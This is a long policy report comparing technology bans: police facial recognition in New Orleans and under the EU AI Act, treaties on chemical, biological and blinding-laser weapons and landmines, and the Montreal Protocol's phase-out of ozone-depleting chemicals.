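New Orleans banned police facial recognition in December 2020, along with some other surveillance tools. According to EPIC (2022), the police had admitted that they hid their use of it from the city council for years. But killings were already rising, and Dave reported that police counted 67% more homicide reports over two years than over the previous two. The police superintendent told the council that officers needed every possible tool. In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use the software to investigate 39 listed crimes. The Louisiana branch of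 the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the change and told Insurance Journal (2022) that there was "absolutely no evidence" that it would reduce violence.

Two weeks later the council added safeguards, including monthly reports to its members. A draft would also have required officers to get a judge's approval before each search. Criminal court judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough, and the council dropped the requirement, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

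Meanwhile a private network was growing outside these rules. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer, has more than 5,000 cameras in the city, mostly on homes and businesses. About 200 of them compare passing faces with a list of wanted people. Officers received the name and location of a possible match through a phone app. They relied on these alerts for two years without telling the public, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025). In *Project Dystopia* (2025), an article for EPIC, Agaro argues that this clearly violated the 2022 ordinance, which limited police to searches in specific cases. Project NOLA's director, Bryan Lagarde, says he was always open about the system.

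Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025 and then asked the council to loosen the rules. The proposed ordinance would have made New Orleans the first American city with an official programme of live scanning, but a sponsor withdrew it on 21 August. The council was still delaying a decision in September, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The cameras kept running, and Lagarde told a reporter in December that his organisation still passes information to law enforcement when it is serious enough (Michigan Public, 2025).

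Crime seems to have driven the 2022 vote. According to Insurance Journal, the vote came as killings reached numbers last seen in the mid-2000s after Hurricane Katrina. Killings had fallen sharply by the time the council refused to approve live scanning in 2025, but public anger at the secrecy and fear that immigration agents would get the data probably also contributed to the refusal.

| Place | Who was barred | What followed | Latest position |
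|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | City departments | Exemption for phones and similar devices after seven months | Ban in force |
| Portland, Oregon, 2020 | City departments and many private businesses | No repeal | Ban in force |
| California, 2020 | Police, for body-camera footage | Ban expired in 2023 | No ban on body cameras |
| New Orleans, 2020 | Police | Permitted for listed crimes from 2022 | Live alerts to city police still lacked approval in late 2025 |
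| Virginia, 2021 | Local and campus police | Permitted for 14 uses, 2022 to 2026 | Ban restored in July 2026 |

Unlike the users of encryption and drones, the users in this table are mostly governments. A company that wants a ban lifted has to persuade officials, whereas a police chief is an official and can ask the council for a change in any year when crime is high. This closeness also weakens enforcement, because the city has to make its own police comply.

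### Wrongful arrests and solved cases

The case for a ban rests partly on arrests of the wrong person. Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation* recounts how police held Randal Reid, a Black logistics analyst from Georgia, for six days in late 2022 because of a false match. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had found at least eight such arrests in the United States. Police do not have to disclose how often they use facial recognition, so the true number is probably higher, and nobody can calculate how often its use leads to a wrongful arrest.

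Error rates also differ by race. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory, found that many programs wrongly matched Black and East Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The best programs showed much smaller differences. In December 2025 Britain's government published tests of the software police use to search their national database. At one lower threshold for a match, searches for white people who were not in the database wrongly returned someone 0.04% of the time. The rate was 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people overall and almost 10% for Black women.

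Virginia's accuracy test would not have caught all of this. The law required a true positive rate of at least 98%, meaning the software nearly always finds the right person when that person is in the database. But a wrongful arrest usually begins with a false positive, when the software returns somebody else, and a program with a high true positive rate can still return many false positives. The law also required similar performance across races and sexes, but set no number. Its rule that a match could not support a warrant protected people better, because officers had to find other evidence before they arrested anyone.

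Supporters point to the fugitives tracked and major cases closed with help from Project NOLA's alerts, which the New Orleans television reporter Schirm (2025) described in *Face Value*. The *Post* counted at least 34 arrests made with the network's help. The searches that the council had authorised were much less successful. Politico reported in 2023 that the police had run 15 over about ten months. Nine found no match, and three of the other six matched the wrong person. Killings in New Orleans have roughly halved since 2022, but 15 searches cannot explain that, and killings fell across the country too.

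The case that live alerts are useful is therefore stronger, but they also worry opponents most, because the cameras scan everyone. The ACLU worries less about accuracy than about a government that can follow anyone through the streets, and better software would make that problem worse.

Two essays from the first years of the bans disagree about how to respond to such doubts. Kentaro Toyama, a professor of information at the University of Michigan, argued in *Bring on the Technology Bans* (2019) that most new digital technologies are not urgent, and that a ban makes rich companies seek permission before release, when control is still possible. Brookings' *AI needs more regulation, not less* preferred early rules on each use and warned that a ban would block good uses along with bad ones. But it accepted that a ban or moratorium might make sense if the only alternative was to correct mistakes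 afterwards. American police were already using the software with almost no rules when the cities acted, which is close to that situation.

### The European prohibition

Virginia's 2022 law allowed searches of recorded images and forbade live tracking. The European Union drew a similar line in Article 5 of its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 February 2025 the article has prohibited police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places. All of the following must be true before the prohibition applies, as explained in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*:

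- the system identifies people from a distance by their bodies or behaviour, without their active involvement, so unlocking a phone does not count;
- it works instantly or without significant delay;
- the place is open to the public, even if somebody owns it or charges for entry;
- the purpose is law enforcement, by the authorities or by someone acting for them.

Article 5 prohibits only the use of live identification by police. A shop may still scan faces to catch thieves for its own purposes, though it must follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems and data protection law. Companies may also still make and sell the equipment.

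National governments can allow police to use live facial recognition for three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to locate or identify a suspect in a serious crime listed in the EU's AI Act, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

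Each exception applies only in countries that have passed a law adopting it. The police there must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. For each use they need advance permission from a judge or an independent authority whose decision binds them. In an emergency they can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. Except for terrorist threats, they may look only for specific people. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the police must report each use to two regulators. New Orleans dropped its plan to require judges' approval when the judges objected, whereas a European police force that cannot find a willing judge or authority cannot use the system.

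Legislators wrote these exceptions into the prohibition from the beginning. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on live biometric surveillance, but national governments wanted their police to be able to use it in some cases, and the two sides agreed on the exceptions that December, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*. The same governments might later have weakened a total ban. The Parliament gave up some protection by conceding the cases that police care about most, but it also removed the most obvious grounds for repeal.

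Critics focus more on the searches that the prohibition leaves out. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) asks whether it is "much ado about nothing", since police may still search recorded footage under the lighter rules for high-risk systems. Under the Commission's guidelines, police cannot avoid the prohibition by adding a small artificial delay, but the prohibition does not cover identifying everyone at a demonstration from recorded footage a week later.

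Little public enforcement has followed. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that by the spring of 2026 the Commission had still not published its template for the rights assessment, and countries may adopt quite different exceptions. Regulators' best-known cases about face searches concern Clearview AI, a private company that built its database from photographs on the internet, and they rest on older data protection law.

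Hungary came closest to testing the AI Act's ban on live facial recognition by police. In March 2025 its parliament banned events including Budapest's Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify attendees. Attendance was a minor offence, far below the Act's four-year threshold, and rights groups argued that searching police photographs fast enough would count as live identification. Tens of thousands of people marched that June anyway. The police then announced that they would not act against participants, which left open how soon after a photograph is taken a search counts as live identification under Article 5.

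## Chemical, biological and laser weapons: bans defined by purpose

The EU's AI Act forbids one police use of live facial recognition but lets companies keep making the systems. Two of the most widely accepted weapons treaties make a similar distinction. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban the weapons outright but allow people to hold, for peaceful purposes, most of the microbes and chemicals that could go into them. Under this approach, called the *general purpose criterion*, whether an agent is banned depends on whether someone holds it for a hostile or a peaceful purpose.

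Under this report's definitions, the conventions therefore combine a ban on weapons with a use-based rule on materials. The bans on exporting encryption and on commercial drone flights came under pressure from people with harmless reasons to break them, but a chemical company has little reason to fight a treaty that permits its business. British officials also consulted the industry intensively before the chemical treaty took effect in 1997.

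### From the Hague to the 1993 treaty

At the 1899 Hague peace conference, a group of governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. In October 1914 German gunners fired shells at Neuve-Chapelle that held an irritant powder packed around shrapnel balls, so spreading gas was not their sole object. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened the valves of several thousand cylinders and let the wind carry roughly 150 tonnes of chlorine into the Allied trenches. This too arguably complied with the wording of the agreement, because a cylinder is not a projectile. Both sides soon used worse gases, and about 91,000 soldiers died of them, around 1% of the war's military dead.

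The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using poison gas and bacteria in war, but not making or storing them. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so they had promised only not to use these weapons first. Italy signed and then dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Iraq, also a party, gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurds in Halabja in 1988. But Germany, Britain and the United States did not use their large stocks on the battlefields of the Second World War.

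Banning possession took much longer. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, which helped make the 1972 convention possible. Negotiators took another twenty years to agree on the chemical treaty, largely because governments wanted a way to check that others had complied.

### One chemical, followed through the text

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans members from ever developing, making, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers equipment designed to deliver them in war. A vaccine maker can therefore grow anthrax bacteria, but it could not justify a tonne of them. The convention doesn't list microbes, set a limit in grams or provide for inspectors. It was still broad enough for NIH's advisory committee to rely on in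 1982, when the committee decided against a prohibition of its own.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention goes further into detail. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals through its action on living processes. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon, and so does every *precursor*, an ingredient used to make one, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. As The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out, the default is prohibition. The treaty permits four kinds of purpose:

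- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work;
- protection against toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks;
- military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as toxic rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including domestic riot control, so police may fire tear gas at a crowd, but an army may not use the same gas as a method of warfare.

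Chlorine counts as a toxic chemical under the definition because it can kill. If a water company keeps fifty tonnes to disinfect a city's supply, that chlorine is not a weapon, because the purpose is peaceful and the quantity fits it. An artillery depot with fifty tonnes and no water to treat would fail the test of quantity, whatever its commander said. If soldiers put chlorine in a shell, both the chlorine and the shell are chemical weapons. They remain so even when stored in separate buildings, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a guide by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty.

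Inspectors could never keep track of chlorine. The Trench puts world production at more than 55 million tonnes a year, so factories take about a minute and a half to make as much as the Germans released at Ypres. The treaty instead has three lists, called *schedules*, of the chemicals most worth watching. The limits below come from the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for factories.

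| Group | Example | Peaceful use | When inspectors may come | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no use except as weapons | Sarin, sulfur mustard | Testing masks and antidotes | Any declared production site | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyeing | Over 10 tonnes a year | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: large commercial use | Phosgene | Making plastics | Over 200 tonnes produced a year | 120 hours |
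| Other organic chemicals | Many | Many | Over 200 tonnes produced a year | 120 hours |
| Chlorine | Chlorine | Water treatment, plastics | No routine inspections | None |

Thiodiglycol, one of the listed chemicals, is an ordinary solvent for inks and dyes and also a direct ingredient of sulfur mustard, the "mustard gas" of the First World War. A factory that handles more than one tonne a year must declare it, according to India's National Authority CWC, and above ten tonnes it can expect inspectors, who check that its records are accurate and that none of the chemical has gone to a prohibited purpose. Even a single kilogram is a chemical weapon if somebody intends it for mustard gas, though a dye works may own a hundred tonnes.

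Schedule 1 comes closest to a technology ban with exemptions. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also limits where a country may make them and the size of the vessels it may use. Members have relaxed the rules slightly for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1 that laboratories use in trace amounts for diagnostic tests. They dropped the requirement to give 30 days' notice before sending five milligrams or less abroad for that purpose.

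These thresholds have held up better than the limits on encryption keys because the tonnages and lists mostly determine who gets inspected, not what is legal. The annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A newly invented poison is already banned as a weapon.

Members can also demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. That member's government cannot refuse and gets only twelve hours' notice. Britain has rehearsed for one, but according to the British guide, no member had ever asked for one.

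### Destroying the stockpiles and breaking the rules

On 7 July 2023 workers at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky destroyed the last chemical munition in the American stockpile. Since 1997 inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared, according to OPCW (2023). The destruction ended eleven years after the treaty's final deadline, and four countries had still not joined the treaty.

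That total counts only the weapons that members declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, a few weeks after rockets filled with sarin had killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes, but inspectors could never confirm that its declaration was complete. President Bashar al-Assad's forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018, and the United States answered both attacks with airstrikes (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). In 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote.

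Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026, inspectors admitted by the new government found undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. In August they verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs. The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that this was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible.

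The Soviet Union committed the worst breach of the biological treaty, beginning as the treaty took effect. It was one of the three governments that kept the official copies, and it was secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian agency called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme mainly from scientists who defected, and in 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

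The Novichok nerve agents, also developed by the Soviet Union, tested the drafting of the chemical treaty. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found the discarded bottle of poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied responsibility. None of the treaty's three schedules named a Novichok at the time. If the treaty had banned only listed chemicals, a state could have argued that it had made the poison legally. The Trench notes that Russia tends to stress the schedules over the general purpose criterion. In 2019 the members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) calls this the first amendment to the schedules since the treaty took effect.

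None of these breaches is decay as this report uses the word. No country has left either convention, and no violator has claimed a right to the weapons. Syria, Russia and the Soviet Union all denied having broken the rules. By contrast, American companies mostly obeyed the export controls on encryption, and officials dropped them anyway. A ban can thus last as law while some governments break it, in the sense that other governments still treat their actions as violations.

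That is a low bar, since a rule that everybody broke in secret would also meet it, and it did not protect the people of Ghouta. Better evidence is that few of the chemical treaty's 193 members are accused of using these weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall also note no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the biological treaty's first fifty years. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a well-run biological attack could pass for a natural outbreak.

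The war in Ukraine is weakening the chemical ban's rule against using tear gas in combat. OPCW laboratories have found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the front line, and Ukraine accuses Russian forces of dropping it into trenches to drive soldiers out. Russia denies this. Tear gas is the one toxic chemical that governments openly keep for use on people, so armies can easily get it.

### Lasers that blind

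By the early 1990s several armies were developing portable lasers that could burn an enemy soldier's retina. Campaigners wanted to ban them before anyone used them in a war. In January 1995 an American delegate, Michael Matheson, opposed a ban, arguing that the trouble it would cause for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. Nine months later, in Vienna, governments adopted the ban as a protocol to an existing treaty on conventional weapons, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

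The wording met the American objection. The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. Armies can keep lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or destroy the sensors on a tank. The ban covers a laser even if blinding people is only one of its combat functions, which closes the loophole that German gunners had used in 1914.

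In other ways this is the weakest of the four treaties. It does not ban building or storing blinding lasers, it has no inspectors, and it does not cover soldiers blinded by accident, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. It also does not cover temporary dazzling. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of briefly blinding some of its sailors with a laser. Even so, no army has openly adopted a weapon meant to blind people permanently.

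### Landmines

The Ottawa Treaty, which 122 countries signed in December 1997, bans *anti-personnel mines* regardless of their purpose. These are mines that a person sets off by stepping on them or coming close. Members may never use, make, stockpile or transfer them, except that they may keep a few to train people in clearing mines. A fenced and marked minefield that a country lays on its own border to slow an invasion is as illegal as mines scattered over a neighbour's farmland. Anti-tank mines remain legal.

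The campaign for the treaty argued that mines explode whether a soldier or a child steps on them, and remain dangerous for decades after a war. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But the United States, Russia, China and India never joined, and people still lay mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

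After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members on Europe's eastern edge gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Ukraine has declared the treaty "suspended" until the war ends, which Canada, the UN and legal experts reject because the text has no provision for suspension, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Finland plans to acquire a million landmines. In an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*, Overton (2026) warns of the danger to civilians.

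These withdrawals are a clear case of decay. All five countries still belong to an older protocol that allows mines but regulates how armies lay them. Long-lasting mines must stay inside marked, fenced areas that soldiers watch. Each of the five has therefore replaced a ban with a use-based rule, openly and through the treaty's withdrawal procedure. Finland's parliament debated the change and voted for it, whereas the Syrian government never had to defend its conduct as policy.

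### Why some of these bans held

A cynical explanation is that armies give up weapons they do not need. *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this explanation to chemical weapons, drawing on an article in *Politico*. Once soldiers had masks, gas killed far fewer than artillery or machine guns did, and the wind sometimes blew it back at the side that released it.

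This explanation fits the landmine treaty best. The big military powers stayed out, and the members that left are close to Russia and now fear its army. It also fits lasers, since the generals kept the rangefinders and guidance systems they cared about. It fits gas less well. Governments would hardly have built more than 72,000 tonnes of a weapon they thought useless, and gas is horribly effective against people without masks, as its use by Iraq and Syria showed. The Soviet programme is also hard to reconcile with the idea that biological weapons had no value. American officials decided they had little use for them, partly because they had nuclear weapons, but Soviet officials had as many nuclear weapons and reached the opposite conclusion.

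The political scientist Richard Price offers a rival account in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He thinks gas acquired a stigma that its cruelty and usefulness cannot explain, since armies went on using flamethrowers and high explosive without much shame. He traces the stigma partly to the Hague agreement of 1899, which marked gas as illegitimate before anyone had a modern gas weapon. The ban's wording did not prevent gas attacks in 1915, but people still saw gas as a separate and shameful kind of weapon. Governments could then point to the earlier promise whenever somebody broke it.

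A taboo is hard to test if the only evidence for it is the restraint it is supposed to explain, but the way violators behave gives separate evidence. Assad had strong military reasons to advertise his gas, which worked by terror, yet he denied using it. Soviet officials hid their weapons laboratories from most of their own government. This secrecy is what one would expect if these weapons carried a stigma, though some of it was also prudence, since Assad wanted to avoid American airstrikes. A similar revulsion probably helped the ban on blinding lasers. Campaigners also stigmatised landmines, but not enough to stop five democracies from openly leaving the treaty banning them when they felt threatened. Norway, which also borders Russia and hosted the 1997 negotiations, has stayed in, so fear of invasion alone does not explain the departures.

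Inspection explains less about compliance than one might expect. The biological and laser treaties have no inspectors, and the landmine treaty relies mostly on its members' own reports, yet governments have largely kept to all three for long periods. Syria used sarin in 2017 while it was answering inspectors' questions. Inspectors did provide confidence that the declared stocks had gone, and they recorded gaps in Syria's declaration that its new government could follow up. Without inspectors, the Soviet Union violated the biological treaty for some seventeen years. Negotiators tried to add inspections to that treaty in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets.

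*Arms and Influence* (1966), by the economist Thomas Schelling, gives a reason to value simple lines. Schelling asked why neither side had used gas on the battlefields of the Second World War, and suggested that "none" was the only limit enemies could agree on without talking. If one side had used a little, nobody could have said how much was too much. The argument applies to both gas and germs, and it also shows why allowing tear gas makes a ban on gas harder to maintain.

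But the landmine treaty has the clearest text of the four, and it is the one losing members. Clear wording also did little for the 1899 agreement, which failed because the word "projectile" was so exact. The chemical treaty's definition depends on intent, which can be hard to prove in a factory. Intent is much easier to prove after an attack like the one in Douma, because disinfecting water can't explain dropping chlorine on an apartment block.

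## Ozone-depleting chemicals: a ban on substances that held

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has no general exemption for peaceful uses. It forbids a factory to make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) even for refrigerators, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a dye works to own a hundred tonnes of a mustard gas ingredient because its purpose is peaceful. French encryption law also blocked harmless uses, but it lasted less than a decade after its 1990 revision. The Montreal Protocol has grown stricter for nearly forty years. Its members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty.

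Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, 15 to 35 km up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they suited refrigerators and spray cans, but they also last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off the molecule. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then loses that atom to a stray oxygen atom and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound. Over Antarctica, icy winter clouds turn those compounds back into reactive ones, so a hole opens when sunlight returns in spring.

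### From spray cans to the chemicals themselves

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted this damage in 1974. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, and a few other countries adopted similar bans. These bans covered only one use, and manufacturers kept finding others. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone each spring over their Antarctic station. Governments then moved from restricting a use to restricting the chemicals themselves, whereas bans on technologies tend to turn into rules about their uses.

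The 1987 text only required rich countries to halve their CFCs by 1998, which fell short of a ban. Governments tightened it repeatedly as evidence of the damage grew. They can speed up the timetable for a chemical already on the list through an *adjustment*, which binds every member after about six months without a new round of ratification. Adding a chemical takes an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Panels of scientists and engineers report regularly on the ozone layer and on substitutes, so negotiators have had fresh evidence.

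| Chemical | Typical use | Limit agreed in 1987 | Phase-out date, rich countries | Phase-out date, poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Refrigeration, foam, spray cans | Cut by half by 1998 | 1996 | 2010 |
| Halons | Fire extinguishers | Freeze | 1994 | 2010 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Solvent, raw material for CFCs | None | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | Cleaning metal | None | 1996 | 2015 |
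| Methyl bromide | Killing pests in soil and stored crops | None | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs | Replacing CFCs | None | 2020 | 2030 |

The later dates apply to 147 developing countries. Since 1991 rich countries have also paid into a Multilateral Fund that covers the extra cost of switching. In 2023 they agreed on almost $1 billion for three years, the most ever, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The sum for 2027 to 2029 is $695 million, of which $335 million is left over from earlier rounds. An expert task force had estimated that $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion was needed, according to the Ozone Secretariat's paper for the meeting that set the sum, *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026).

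The treaty also limits trade with countries outside it. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. In 1997 they agreed to license all imports and exports, and banned trade in methyl bromide with countries that had not accepted controls on it (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026)). Smuggling was one reason for the licences. Factories in developing countries could still make CFCs legally, and in the mid-1990s smugglers brought thousands of tonnes a year into the United States.

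A ten-member committee examines countries that miss their targets. It usually asks for a plan and offers help before it threatens anything. Russia, for example, missed the 1996 deadline and closed its CFC plants in 2000 with foreign money.

### Exemptions that shrank

A country could ask to keep making CFCs for an *essential use*, one that was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no workable substitute. Most of the CFCs made under these exemptions went into asthma inhalers, which used them to push out the drug. In the late 1990s, inhalers worldwide used about 10,000 tonnes a year, around 1% of the world's annual CFC production before the treaty. Governments approved about 2,300 tonnes for 2010, when the ban reached poorer countries, and 183 tonnes for 2015, all for China.

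The exemption shrank because drug companies developed inhalers with another propellant, but the new inhalers were under patent in the United States and cost patients more. Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2015 that the average out-of-pocket price of an albuterol inhaler rose from $13.60 to $25 when the United States banned the old kind.

Methyl bromide came closer to the pattern of the American drone exemptions. Farmers injected it into soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes, and they lobbied hard to keep it. From 2005, a rich country could get a *critical use* exemption if losing the gas would seriously disrupt a market and growers had no feasible alternative. In 2004, American companies could make or import up to 30% of the country's 1991 level. In 2005, the first year of the ban, exemptions let American farmers use more than that, 37% of the 1991 level, though part of it came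 from old stocks. The 37% included 611 tonnes that EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005) added in August.

The table shows what happened next. The percentages are of the 1991 baseline of 25,528 tonnes given in the American government's *Other Regulatory Information*.

| Year | American critical-use exemptions (tonnes) | Share of 1991 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 21% |
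| 2011 | 2,055 | 8% |
| 2014 | 442 | 1.7% |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% |
| 2017 | 0 | 0% |

Each methyl bromide exemption lasted one year and covered a fixed tonnage for a named crop. To renew it, a government had to show an international panel of specialists that growers were still looking for alternatives, and the panel could recommend less than the government wanted. The panel was collecting proof that farmers could do without the gas, whereas the aviation officials who exempted film companies from the drone ban were collecting proof that paid flights were safe. Only one country held a critical-use exemption for 2025.

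Other exemptions have not shrunk. Exporters may still fumigate grain, timber and other cargo with methyl bromide to kill pests before shipping. This quarantine use has no cap and has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, more than the largest exemption the United States ever received for its farmers.

By far the largest exemption is for *feedstock*, a chemical that a factory uses up in making another. Carbon tetrachloride, for example, is used to make modern refrigerants. The treaty leaves feedstock out of its limits on the assumption that the process consumes it entirely, according to the American campaign group NRDC. Members reported making almost 596,000 tonnes of supposedly phased-out substances in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform made up 97% of that total. The total is about half the weight of CFCs that the world made each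 year when production peaked in the late 1980s.

Factories release some of the ozone-depleting chemicals they make as feedstock, and the ban would have failed if they released all of them. A study by Stefan Reimann and colleagues in *Nature Communications* found that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that emissions were about 3.6% of production, according to *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery* in the trade publication Refindustry. A 1994 estimate for well-run plants was 0.5%. At 3.6%, about 21,000 of the 596,000 tonnes made in 2024 would have leaked. According to the study, such leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by seven years.

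Industry has a partial answer. Much of the growth has been in chemicals that do less damage per tonne, and feedstock use, weighted by that damage, peaked in 1993. Plants in the European Union also report leaking far less than 3.6%. Making every plant meet the standard of the best ones might therefore be a cheaper remedy than a ban, but a negotiating group on feedstock broke up without agreement in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025)).

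### The missing CFC-11

CFC-11 is a liquid that manufacturers used to blow bubbles into insulating foam. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leak it, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly and the amount in the air to fall as well.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Leaks from old foam could not plausibly explain such a large rise, so somebody was probably making the chemical again. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which indicated a source in the north, and measurements in Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia.

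Two investigations narrowed down the source. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency contacted Chinese foam companies that summer, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used air measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. The readings spiked when the wind blew from China, and the team ran weather models backwards to work out where the polluted air had come from. They reported in 2019 that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The stations could not detect emissions from most of the rest of the world, so nobody has located the remainder with the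 same confidence.

China inspected foam factories and closed illegal plants. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, their level before the rise. A second team found a matching fall in eastern China.

The ban had therefore failed for about six years in one region, and scientists had detected this without the country's own reports. No government argued that the foam makers should be allowed to continue. But the detection depended partly on luck, because the two stations happened to be downwind. Scientists now see a similar gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making HCFC-22. Reported emissions dropped steeply around 2014 while measured emissions did not, and NRDC cites studies that attribute 20% to 50% of the gap to eastern and northern China. At the treaty's annual meeting in November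 2026, governments encouraged one another to share data on this voluntarily, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

### The state of the ozone layer

The treaty's scientific panel publishes an assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that, if countries kept to current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Since about 2000, the level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone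 Depletion* (2026) page. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research in which feedstock leaks and spacecraft debris together delay recovery by up to a decade.

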